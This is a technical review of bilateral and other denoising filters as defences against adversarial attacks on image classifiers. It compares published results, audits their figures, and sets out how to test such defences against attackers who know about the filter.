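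The Gaussian filter probably scored low because of its settings. With a large spatial width, it weights every pixel in its window almost equally, as a mean filter does, so a well-tuned one should have matched the mean filter. The bilateral filter also becomes a mean filter when both its widths are very large, so its best setting should do about as well as a mean filter or better. A lower score means the search missed that setting. Because Tang and colleagues tuned one parameter at a time, their ranking may understate what the bilateral filter can do.

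### Subsets that favour one filter

For each of three filters, Tang and colleagues selected more than 20,000 images that the network labelled correctly after that filter was applied, then tested the other two filters on the same images. The table gives percentage accuracy for the weaker PGD attack, with an epsilon of about 3 grey levels.

| Images selected for | Anisotropic diffusion | Bilateral | Mean |
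|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropic diffusion | 100 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Bilateral | 92.8 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Mean | 93.6 | 89.3 | 100 |

Each filter does better by 6 to 12 points on its own subset, so a paper that reported only one row would appear to show that one filter was clearly better. A random sample of 20,000 images would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, but a large test set does not prevent bias if the selection depends on the result.

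Selection can also happen by accident, for instance if researchers keep only images that the classifier labels confidently, or use only a few classes. Suppose recovery rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across classes. The average over ten randomly chosen classes would have a standard error of about 6 points, however many images each class contained.

The table also gives some indication of how the filters compare on the whole dataset. Let B and M be the numbers of images whose labels the bilateral and mean filters restore. If each subset contained all of its filter's successes, the number of images restored by both filters would equal both 0.938 · B and 0.893 · M. B/M would then be 0.952, meaning that the bilateral filter restored about 5% fewer labels than the mean filter. Calculating B/M from each filter's overlap with anisotropic diffusion gives the same ratio to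 three decimal places. Tang and colleagues describe the subsets as selections of high-confidence images, but agreement this close suggests that the subsets contained all the successes.

The mean and bilateral filters both restored the original label on 64.6% of the images, only the mean filter did on 7.7%, and only the bilateral filter did on 4.3%. That would put the totals at about 72.3% for the mean filter and 68.9% for the bilateral filter, compared with 72.2% for anisotropic diffusion.

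A small test could easily miss or even reverse a difference of this size. If both filters were tested on the same 100 random images, the bilateral filter would score higher than the mean filter about one time in eight, although it is worse overall. With 500 images, this would happen about one time in a hundred. But if two papers each tested one of the filters on their own 500 images, the bilateral filter would score higher about one time in nine. Testing both filters on the same images is more reliable because most images are easy for both or hard for both, so they don't affect the difference between the scores.

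### Other comparisons with a bilateral filter

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) proposes replacing about 100 randomly chosen pixels with random neighbours and then smoothing the image. The experiments used 1,000 random ImageNet images, minus those the classifier already got wrong, and an attacker unaware of the defence. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over six attacks, depended on the smoothing method:

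| Smoothing method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Wavelet denoising | 87.5 |
| Deconvolution | 85.1 |
| Anisotropic diffusion | 84.1 |
| Bilateral filter | 78.1 |
| Total variation denoising | 77.3 |

(Wavelet denoising splits an image into components of different scales and shrinks the weak ones.)

These figures apparently include the pixel replacement, because wavelet denoising alone averaged only 64% in another of the paper's tests. Replacement alone averaged 88% when the classifier took a majority vote over ten random versions of each image. Voting added about 3 points to the full method, so a single run of replacement alone would probably have scored about 85%. If so, adding the bilateral filter made the defence worse. But the paper does not give the filter's widths, and its wavelet method had the benefit of tuning on 300 separate images. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial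 Example Defenses* (2018) showed that the full defence failed completely against an informed attacker.

The filters rank differently from study to study. Total variation denoising came last here but first in Ahmed and colleagues' test on bone fractures, where the bilateral filter had the lowest average of the four filters.

Like the bilateral filter, non-local means weights pixels by similarity, but it compares whole patches, so noise in a single pixel disturbs its weights less. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, the stronger of two non-local means filters restored slightly more images than a 2-by-2 median filter after iterative FGSM (44% versus 42%) and Carlini-Wagner attacks (94% versus 89%), but clearly fewer after FGSM (23% versus 36%) and DeepFool (55% versus 71%).

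Stalder and colleagues appear to have made the only direct comparison from 2025 or 2026 that includes a bilateral filter. They trained the network EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 images that had been either bilaterally filtered or JPEG-compressed at quality 25, and then attacked the network and its filter together. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Images | No filter | Bilateral | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
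| Clean | 74.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| FGSM | 3.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| L-infinity attack | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| L2 attack | 1.3 | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| Random noise | 31.9 | 60.3 | 46.9 |

The bilateral filter was clearly better against the L2 attack, while JPEG was somewhat better against FGSM. The last row used random noise with a standard deviation of about 44 grey levels, far larger than the 8-level limit on the L-infinity attack, so a filter's success against random noise is a poor guide to its success against an attack. Stalder and colleagues also compared filters under FGSM at several strengths. Twenty bilateral passes did better than a median filter against weak attacks, but accuracy fell more gradually with the median filter as the attacks grew stronger. This fits the idea that a bilateral filter preserves strong perturbations as if they were edges.

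Gu, in *Robustness of Face Recognition Adversarial Based on Image Denoising* (2025), reports that non-local means beats bilateral, mean and median filtering. This review contains no new experiments and attributes the result to Dziugaite and colleagues, whose paper is about JPEG compression, so the ranking should not count as evidence for any of the four filters.

Other recent studies did not test the bilateral filter, but they also disagree about which simple defence is best. In *ForensicsSAM* (2025), on detecting forged images, Gaussian blur worked better than JPEG compression, resizing or added noise, all of which helped only marginally. In *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for systems that control simulated machines from images, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance, but recovery varied so much between tasks that the paper warns against relying on averages. *Revisiting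 Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that median filtering helps a stop-sign detector against simple attacks, raising its precision under FGSM from 90% to 97%. However, its results depend heavily on the attack.

### Differences between classifiers

Early results suggested that the choice of classifier made little difference. Ratzlaff and Li restored 94 to 99% of labels on each of three networks, but their oracle choice of settings pushes every result towards 100%, which would hide most differences between networks. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* provides better evidence because it used the same settings throughout. Accuracy after the defence, averaged over the six attacks, was 87% on ResNet-50, 89% on Inception v3 and 86% on a third network.

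The cost to clean images can differ more. *MissClick* (2026) attacks two models that look at a screenshot and choose where to click, OS-Atlas and UGround. The attacker was unaware of the filters. JPEG at quality 75 and a light Gaussian blur both cut the success of untargeted attacks from about 75% to below 21% on OS-Atlas, and from 73% to below 17% on UGround. JPEG lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points on OS-Atlas but only 0.8 on UGround, and blur lowered it by 3.4 and 0.6 points. A filter that is cheap for one model can thus be expensive for another that does the same job. (These figures apply only to unaware attackers. In *Keep It Real* (2025), accuracy with JPEG drops from 66% to 9% when PGD takes the compression into account.)

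### Six simple defences on three networks

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, report much larger differences between classifiers. They took 500 small photographs from the Tiny ImageNet dataset that three networks all labelled correctly at 224 by 224 pixels. They attacked each network with FGSM, without tailoring the attack to the defences. They then tried six defences, none of them a bilateral filter, without retraining the networks.

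ResNet50 uses ordinary convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels and channels in one step. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are designed for phones and other small devices, and use depthwise-separable convolutions, which save computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels. The table gives the recovery rate in per cent at the smallest epsilon, 0.001.

| Defence | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
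|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding colours to 4 bits | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian blur, then JPEG | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 29.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| 5×5 median | 22.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 |
| Halving the size and enlarging again | 15.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

At larger epsilons, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%.

Mukta and colleagues define their success rate as a share of all the images, but they appear to have counted only successful attacks. FGSM fooled ResNet50 on 471 of the 500 images, and one of the ResNet50 rates in the table, 52.23%, is 246 out of 471. The other ResNet50 rates also correspond to whole numbers of images out of 471, and the MobileNetV2 rates to whole numbers out of 454, the number of successful attacks on that network. This makes them true recovery rates, which are more useful than the measure the paper defines.

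The EfficientNetB0 results probably come from an error in the pixel scale. Mukta and colleagues measured image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike. For EfficientNetB0 it was 4.56 decibels at every epsilon. This corresponds to a typical error of 59% of the pixel range, about the same as replacing each photograph with a blank image. PSNR is calculated from two images before either enters the network, so it cannot be affected by scaling inside the network, which is the explanation Mukta and colleagues give.

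Other results support this explanation. The attack's success on EfficientNetB0 fell slightly as epsilon grew, from 100% to 99.4%, although a stronger attack should normally work at least as well. If the network received attacked images on the wrong scale, it would mislabel nearly all of them at any epsilon, and no filter could restore the labels. The clean images seem to have been on the right scale, because accuracy on them fell further as the Gaussian blur got stronger, by 8 points at σ = 0.5, 26 at σ = 1 and 37 at σ = 2. These losses are useful evidence that smoothing images can reduce EfficientNetB0's accuracy, but the 0.6% recovery rate is weak evidence about the network.

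The comparison between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 also has problems. The PSNR for ResNet50 at an epsilon of 0.05 equals that for MobileNetV2 at 0.1, so the attack apparently changed ResNet50's images twice as much for the same stated epsilon. At 0.001, the PSNR is 51.16 decibels for both networks, which means a typical error of 0.7 grey levels. But on pixels from −1 to 1, an epsilon of 0.001 is only an eighth of a grey level. Truncating pixel values to whole grey levels would explain the larger error. Values that the attack had raised slightly would return to the original, while those it had lowered would drop by a full level. If half of the values dropped, the typical error would be √0.5, or 0.71 levels.

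Images made to attack either of these two networks fooled the other 100% of the time, although direct attacks at epsilon 0.001 succeeded only 94% and 91% of the time. This is also odd, because attacks usually work less well on a network they weren't made for. One possible reason is that the standard versions of the two networks expect different pixel formats, and the transferred images may have stayed in the first network's format.

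Mukta and colleagues conclude that depthwise-separable convolutions make filtering fail, and write that nobody had tested this before. However, Xu and colleagues used MobileNet, an earlier network of the same kind, in their 2017 ImageNet tests. Their median filter restored most labels after minimal-change attacks, but only about a fifth after FGSM. Stalder and colleagues also found that bilateral filtering raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet from 10.9% to 27.0% under an L-infinity attack of 4 grey levels, although that network had been trained on filtered images. Depthwise-separable networks may still be harder to protect, but comparing three networks that differ in many other ways cannot establish that this kind of convolution is the cause.

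The Gaussian blur result is the closest guide to how a bilateral filter would perform. A perturbation of one grey level is tiny compared with any usual range width, so in flat areas a bilateral filter would remove as much of it as a Gaussian filter of the same spatial width. Near edges, it would keep more of both the picture and the perturbation. The 29% recovery on ResNet50 is therefore a reasonable first guess for a bilateral filter with a spatial width of 2 pixels, but the study doesn't show whether preserving edges would raise or lower that figure.

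### Image quality as a guide to recovery

The finding about image quality applies more directly to bilateral filtering. Mukta and colleagues compared PSNR, a measure of image quality, with recovery of the original label across 14 filter settings. The rank correlation was −0.31 for ResNet50 and 0.09 for MobileNetV2. Neither is statistically significant, though with only 14 settings even a correlation of 0.5 would not be.

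A stronger argument is that the attacked images had a PSNR of 51 decibels before filtering, yet the network mislabelled them. Rounding them to 4 bits lowered the PSNR to 34 decibels but restored more than half of the labels. Choosing a bilateral filter by how closely its output resembles the original could therefore favour filters that do almost nothing. Mukta and colleagues' composite score has this weakness because it gives half its weight to PSNR and structural similarity. An unfiltered attacked image would score about 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for the median filter.

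### The proposed detector

Mukta and colleagues suggest using the defences to detect attacks rather than to restore labels. Their detector, like Xu and colleagues', would reject an image if filtering changed its class probabilities by more than a threshold.

Their evidence suggests the opposite. On EfficientNetB0, filtering lowered clean accuracy by an average of 23 points (they report 24), and they say it left predictions for adversarial images largely unchanged. If so, clean images would exceed the threshold more often than adversarial ones, and the detector would reject ordinary pictures and let attacks through.

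Reversing the rule, so that the system rejects every image whose label survives filtering, would not solve the problem. Even after the 5-by-5 median filter, which disturbed clean images most, 55% of them kept their correct label, so the system would reject more than half of clean images.

The low recovery rates also do not show that the predictions stayed the same, because filtering could have replaced one wrong label with another. Only the differences in class probabilities could show whether the predictions changed, and Mukta and colleagues do not report them for either clean or adversarial images. A test of the detector would need these differences for both kinds of image, correctly scaled, and the share of clean images the detector rejects at each threshold. The same test would work for a bilateral filter.

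## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows about it

Most of the recovery rates so far were measured against attackers who didn't know about the filter. An informed attacker treats the filter F and the classifier f as a single function, f(F(x)), and attacks that function.

### The filter as one more layer

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and a gradient attack needs only the gradient of the loss through the whole chain. A filter at the front adds one more operation. Carlini and Wagner made this point in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) about the 3-by-3 averaging filter that Li and Li had proposed. Averaging over a window is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so the filtered classifier is a slightly deeper network. The filter undid 80% of Carlini-Wagner images made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same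 attack on the deeper network, the average distance from the original image to the adversarial one was no larger than without the filter.

The bilateral filter is not a convolution, because its weights depend on the image. But its formula is differentiable, so the same attack applies.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested median smoothing in the same way. They drew 100 test images from each of two datasets, dropped those the network misclassified, and included the median filter in the model the attack optimised against. The attack succeeded on every remaining image. The table gives the average L2 change it needed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

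| Dataset | No filter | 2×2 median | 3×3 median | 5×5 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 | – | – |

Xu and colleagues had rated the 3-by-3 filter best for MNIST and the 2-by-2 filter best for CIFAR-10. Neither filter forced the attacker to change the images more. With at most 100 images per dataset, a difference as small as that between 1.29 and 1.38 means little, but a large protective effect would have been visible. The 5-by-5 filter more than halved the change the attacker needed to make, perhaps because a window that wide erases much of a thin pen stroke and leaves the digit closer to another class.

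### The Jacobian argument

Stalder and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a filter should make the informed attacker's task harder. They consider an idealised filter that leaves every natural image unchanged, shrinks any deviation from a natural image, and is smooth. For a small perturbation a, a smooth filter acts almost linearly:

F(x + a) ≈ F(x) + D · a = x + D · a

D is the filter's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output value per unit change in each input value. Suppose that a would fool the bare classifier. To deliver a to the classifier, the attacker must submit D⁻¹ · a, which the filter turns back into a. Since D shrinks every perturbation, its inverse enlarges every perturbation. Stalder and colleagues bound the enlargement by

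‖a‖ / λ_max ≤ ‖D⁻¹ · a‖ ≤ ‖a‖ / λ_min

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of D, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. A filter that halved every perturbation would force the attacker to double it. With a fixed budget r, the attacker could then reach only those wrongly labelled images that lie within r/2 of the original. If the filter erases a direction completely, D has no inverse, and an attack that needs that direction fails.

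Real bilateral filters don't have these properties. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every real filter changes natural images. This affects security as well as clean accuracy, because filtering can move an unperturbed image closer to a decision boundary, leaving the attacker less distance to cover.

The bilateral filter also fails to shrink some perturbations. Adding a constant to an image adds the same constant to the output, so D has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the lower bound does not guarantee that the attacker needs a larger perturbation. On steep soft edges, the filter's derivative exceeds 1 and the filter enlarges some perturbations, so the attacker can submit a smaller perturbation than the classifier receives.

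The bounds also require the filter's Jacobian to be symmetric or close to it, because only then do eigenvalues limit how much a matrix stretches vectors. A bilateral filter's Jacobian generally isn't, since the filter divides each pixel's weighted sum by that pixel's own total weight. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has no eigenvalue above 0.5, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (1, 0.5), which is 12% longer.

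The linear approximation is also doubtful, because it requires changes that are small compared with the range width. Most passes of Stalder and colleagues' CIFAR-10 filter have a range width of 13 grey levels, while an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can push two neighbouring pixels 16 levels further apart.

Even a filter that met all these conditions would protect less than the inverse Jacobian suggests, because the attacker doesn't have to deliver the same perturbation a. Any perturbation that crosses the boundary after filtering will work. Suppose the classifier responds equally to a fine pattern and a broad one, and the attack succeeds when the amounts of the two add up to 1. Without a filter, the smallest successful attack uses 0.5 of each, with an L2 norm of 0.71. If a filter keeps 10% of the fine pattern and 90% of the broad one, delivering the original perturbation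 would take 5.0 of the fine pattern and 0.56 of the broad one, about seven times the original norm. But the attacker can instead use 0.12 of the fine pattern and 1.10 of the broad one, which contribute 0.01 and 0.99 after filtering. The norm of this attack is only 1.6 times the original.

Retraining the classifier on filtered images can weaken the protection further, because the network can learn to amplify whatever the filter leaves. The argument compares attacks on one fixed classifier, so it doesn't cover this case. If the filter halves a useful pattern, the next layer can learn to double it, which also doubles whatever the attacker added to that pattern.

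### What a fair test needs

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about a defence except small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers qualify, but a filter's widths hardly do, because the useful range is narrow and an attacker could compute one perturbation that works against many settings. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to unaware attackers a bare minimum and see no justification for studying it. That is too strict for someone who wants to know how a filter performs against careless attackers, but such results cannot show how it would perform against a determined one.

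The attack should use the gradient of the loss through the filter and the classifier together. If the filter runs many times, the gradient must be traced back through every pass, which requires storing all the intermediate images or recomputing them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes memory as a main obstacle to testing defences that clean an image in many random steps, and notes that these defences are particularly vulnerable once attackers compute the gradients accurately.

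Some filters have no usable gradient. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real filter in the forward direction but replaces it with a similar differentiable function when computing the gradient. Since a denoiser's output looks much like its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function:

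∇ₓJ(f(F(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z J(f(z), y), evaluated at z = F(x)

The attacker filters the image, computes the gradient of the classifier alone at the filtered image, and applies the step to the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still works. Athalye and colleagues used this approximation against JPEG compression, one of the transformations in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. For total variation smoothing, which that defence combines with randomly dropped pixels, they also averaged over the randomness. The paper's strongest transformation had kept accuracy above 60%, and their attack reduced it to 0%.

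A substitute can also help when the filter is differentiable, because an exact gradient may still point in a useless direction. In *Keep It Real*, Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images, seemed robust when attackers used its true gradients, but accuracy collapsed when they used substitutes. Using the identity as the substitute for a bilateral filter ignores the smoothing, so the attack favours fine patterns that the filter will remove. A Gaussian blur of similar width might be a better substitute.

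If a defence is random, the gradient for one draw may not suit the next, so the attacker can average the gradient over several draws at each step. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). According to *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026), the mean squared error of this average is inversely proportional to the number of draws. The attacker doesn't need averaging against a bilateral filter alone, which always gives the same output for the same image, but does need it if the defence adds noise before filtering. Ye and colleagues tested such a defence using exact gradients through 50 bilateral passes, averaged over the noise. Carlini and colleagues recommend also running the attack with the randomness fixed. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

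The attack must also run long enough. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. At a limit of 8 grey levels, they expect attacks that know the model to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that act on web pages. Its main attack already used exact gradients for every step except JPEG, but running it for longer on 20 pages lowered one defence's accuracy by another 15 points.

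An evaluation should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Reporting each attack separately can make a defence look stronger than it is, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

### Signs of gradient masking

A low accuracy under attack is easy to believe, because each success comes with an image that fools the classifier. A high accuracy is harder to interpret, since either the defence or the attack may be responsible. Gradient masking produces the same high figure as real robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it, each of which contradicts something that must hold for a properly working attack:

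- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attacker could always stop after one step.
- An attack without access to the model beats one with access. The better-informed attacker could have used the same method.
- Attacks with no size limit fail on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
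- A larger epsilon does not raise the success rate. Every change that fits a small limit also fits a larger one.

These signs have exposed real mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) notes that a defence called Sabre had higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM in its original evaluation. Correcting one line of code broke the defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marks on ballots, one network's accuracy was zero at an epsilon of 64 grey levels but 45% at 255, where the attacker can change each pixel to any value.

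A defence that shows none of these signs may still fail. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case of masking.

### BFNet, a classifier with a built-in filter

Ratzlaff and Li tested their filter against an attacker who knew about it. They put the permutohedral-lattice version of the bilateral filter in front of Inception V3 and Inception-ResNet V2, kept the networks' existing weights, and called the result BFNet. The attacks used gradients computed through both the filter and the network.

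They first ran DeepFool and L-BFGS. The table gives the average size of the change these attacks made over 1,000 images. The number before the slash is the average without the filter, and the number after it is the average with the filter.

| Attack | Network | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Inception V3 | 0.43 / 148.29 | 0.015 / 0.621 |
| DeepFool | Inception-ResNet V2 | 0.44 / 187.45 | 0.025 / 0.793 |
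| L-BFGS | Inception V3 | 0.67 / 90.52 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| L-BFGS | Inception-ResNet V2 | 0.77 / 90.65 | 0.06 / 0.65 |

For DeepFool on Inception V3, the L2 distance rose by a factor of 345. Ratzlaff and Li take this as evidence of a very robust model and point out that the changes had become plainly visible.

A minimal-change attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the classifier, and a worse attack gives a higher limit. He et al. show this with colour rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. On MNIST images rounded to 3 bits, one of their attacks needed an average L2 change of 1.43, while another needed 5.72.

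The BFNet distances are so large that a poor attack is the more likely explanation. On a 299-by-299 colour image with pixel values from −1 to 1, an L2 change of 148 means a typical change of about 36 grey levels per value. Given the usual spread of pixel values in ImageNet, that is more than 60% of the distance from the photograph to a uniform grey image.

In the transfer test by Zhang et al., all the PGD images fooled Inception V3 through a bilateral filter, with an average L2 change of about 10 on BFNet's scale. An informed attacker could reuse those images, so 148 would overstate the change needed to fool that filter by more than ten times. Ratzlaff and Li don't give BFNet's filter widths, and fooling a stronger filter would take a larger change, but a difference in filter strength seems unlikely to explain a fourteenfold gap.

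The error could arise from the formula DeepFool uses to choose its step size. The attack estimates the distance to a boundary by dividing the gap between two class scores by the length of the gradient of that gap. If the gap is 5 and the gradient has length 10, the estimated distance is 0.5. If the filter reduces the length of the computed gradient to 0.05 without making the classifier correspondingly less sensitive to larger changes, the estimate becomes 100, and DeepFool takes a step of that length. The attack would eventually change the label, but it would alter the image far more than necessary.

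### An audit of the BFNet success rates

Ratzlaff and Li also attacked BFNet with FGSM and with ten steps of Momentum FGSM at six values of epsilon. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, again with the unfiltered result before the slash and the filtered result after it.

| Epsilon | FGSM, Inception V3 | Momentum, Inception V3 | FGSM, Inception-ResNet V2 | Momentum, Inception-ResNet V2 |
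|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.2 / 30.2 | 58.8 / 21.0 | 58.8 / 42.6 | 89.1 / 59.0 |
| 0.15 | 78.6 / 36.6 | 65.6 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 55.4 | 90.6 / 38.6 |
| 0.3 | 93.2 / 46.6 | 88.2 / 42.2 | 88.2 / 75.4 | 92.2 / 59.4 |
| 0.5 | 99.0 / 63.2 | 98.0 / 52.4 | 98.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 74.6 |
| 0.75 | 100.0 / 90.8 | 99.6 / 53.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 80.2 |
| 1.0 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 70.8 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 91.8 |

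At an epsilon of 0.3, or 38 grey levels, the filter cut FGSM's success on Inception V3 from 93.2% to 46.6%. The other results in the table are reason to doubt that the filter gives substantial protection.

At an epsilon of 1.0, the attacker can turn every image solid grey, because every pixel value between −1 and 1 lies within 1.0 of the midpoint. (Carlini and colleagues make the same point for an epsilon of 0.5 on pixels from 0 to 1.) The classifier gives these identical pictures the same label, which is wrong for about 99.9% of them if the images are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Yet momentum FGSM succeeded on only 70.8% of images on the filtered Inception V3. Nearly all of the remaining 29% had adversarial versions within the epsilon limit, but the attack did not find them.

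The momentum attack was also weaker than one-step FGSM on both filtered networks for most values of epsilon. The largest gap was on Inception V3 at an epsilon of 0.75, where FGSM succeeded on 90.8% of images and the momentum attack on 53.4%. An attacker who tried both and kept whichever worked would have succeeded on at least 90.8% of them.

On Inception-ResNet V2 with the filter, the momentum attack's success rate fell from 59.0% to 38.6% when epsilon rose from 0.1 to 0.15, and then returned to 59.4%. With 1,000 images, a 20-point drop is too large to be sampling error. The 38.6% might be a typo for 58.6%.

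Masking by the filter cannot explain all the problems, because some also appear in the results for the unfiltered networks. The momentum attack on unfiltered Inception V3 has the same six success rates as FGSM on unfiltered Inception-ResNet V2, from 58.8% to 99.6%. Two different attacks on two different networks would almost never match to a tenth of a point at all six values, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The unfiltered baseline for one of the attacks is therefore unknown.

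The figures also conflict with another table in the same paper. In that table, unfiltered Inception V3 labels 30.1% of FGSM images correctly at a limit of 0.3, but a success rate of 93.2% would leave at most 6.8% correctly labelled. For the momentum attack, the table gives an accuracy of 0.1%, which would mean a higher success rate than the 88.2% reported here. 46 of the 48 success rates are also multiples of 0.2%, which would be normal for a test on 500 images but extremely unlikely for the 1,000 that Ratzlaff and Li say they used.

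Weak attacks, masked gradients and reporting errors probably all contributed. Ten steps are few by the standard of Carlini and colleagues. If the step size did not grow with epsilon, ten steps might not have reached the larger limits. That would explain why the success rate on the filtered Inception V3 hardly rose between 0.5 and 0.75, but not why it then jumped to 70.8%. The lattice implementation could have masked the gradients. If it treated each pixel's location in the five-dimensional space as fixed, its gradients could point in the wrong direction near edges, and repeated steps would keep following them.

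It is also unclear what counts as a successful attack. If any wrong label counts, the ordinary errors of unfiltered Inception V3 would give a success rate of 21.2% without an attack, so the momentum attack's 21.0% at an epsilon of 0.1 would show no measurable effect.

BFNet may still offer some protection. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined thirteen defences, argues that a technique may have merit even if its original evaluation was inadequate, but that claiming so requires testing it against a strong attack designed for it. For BFNet, that would mean running PGD for several hundred steps with both exact and substitute gradients, adding an attack that uses no gradients, and counting an image as robust only if every attack failed. Ratzlaff and Li also combined BFNet with adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself.

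### Classifiers trained with the filter

Stalder and colleagues report the most recent results for the filter alone against informed attackers. They trained EfficientNet-B0 on filtered or JPEG-compressed images, so the network could adapt to the preprocessing. The table shows accuracy in per cent and adds two attacks and Imagenet10 results to the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison. The L-infinity limit was 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Imagenet10.

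| Dataset | Defence | Clean | FGSM | APGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 74.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bilateral | 69.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG | 70.0 | 12.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Imagenet10 | None | 87.9 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 11.5 | – |
| Imagenet10 | Bilateral | 86.7 | 42.9 | 27.0 | 28.1 | – |

(APGD is the version of PGD that sets its own step size. The 50-step attack was designed to average over randomness, but with a deterministic filter it is ordinary PGD.)

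On CIFAR-10, the bilateral filter raised accuracy under APGD from 0.2% to 1.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. JPEG compression did no better, reaching 0.6% under APGD. These low accuracies under attack are convincing even though the attack was short, because a stronger one could only lower them further. Testing with FGSM alone would have made both defences look much more effective.

The filter did better against the L2 version of APGD, with 11.9% accuracy, but that attack was allowed smaller changes. Its L2 limit of 0.51 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.3 grey levels per value, compared with up to 8 for the L-infinity attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit, and the filter did not help against it. Stalder and colleagues don't report how large its changes were, so the filter may still have forced the attacker to alter the images more.

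The filter on its own did best on Imagenet10, where it raised accuracy under APGD from 10.9% to 27.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.2 points. The gain is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 2 to 3 points. The setup differed from CIFAR-10 in several ways, including a limit half as large and a much wider range width. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, that range width made the filter close to a plain blur, so preserving edges may have contributed little to the gain. A network trained on images blurred by the same amount would have shown whether it did.

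The attacks on Imagenet10 may also have been too weak. The undefended network still had 10.9% accuracy at a limit of 4 grey levels, whereas Huang and colleagues used PGD to reduce an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0% at 2.6 levels. Having only ten classes makes the attack somewhat harder, but ten steps from a single start may not have been enough. The 50-step attack did no better, though its steps of 2 grey levels were coarse for a limit of 4.

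Stalder and colleagues also ran their own attack, TABPDA, designed to avoid gradient masking in their combined defence of noise and filtering. Accuracy with the filter alone was 30.7% under TABPDA, higher than under APGD. This is weak evidence against masking, because TABPDA was also weaker against the undefended network, leaving 16.1% accuracy compared with APGD's 10.9%. After testing the combined defence, they suspect that the bilateral filter masks gradients to some extent. They ran neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack on the networks with only the filter, so 27.0% is an upper limit on the Imagenet10 network's true accuracy under attack.

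## Combining the filter with noise and adversarial training

Adding a filter in front of an existing classifier gives it smoother images than the ones it was trained on. Training the classifier with the filter in place removes this mismatch, because the network can learn to use the outlines and shading that survive smoothing. Researchers report accuracy on true labels for these networks, because there is no unfiltered version of the network whose original label the filter could restore.

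Adversarial training can include the filter in the attack. For a filter F and a classifier f with weights θ, the goal is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(f(F(x + δ)), y) ]

For each training image x with label y, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss J most after filtering. Training then changes the weights to lower that loss. The network therefore learns mainly from perturbations that get through the filter. The filter adds protection only if these perturbations are easier to resist than those an attacker could use without the filter.

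### BFNet with adversarial training

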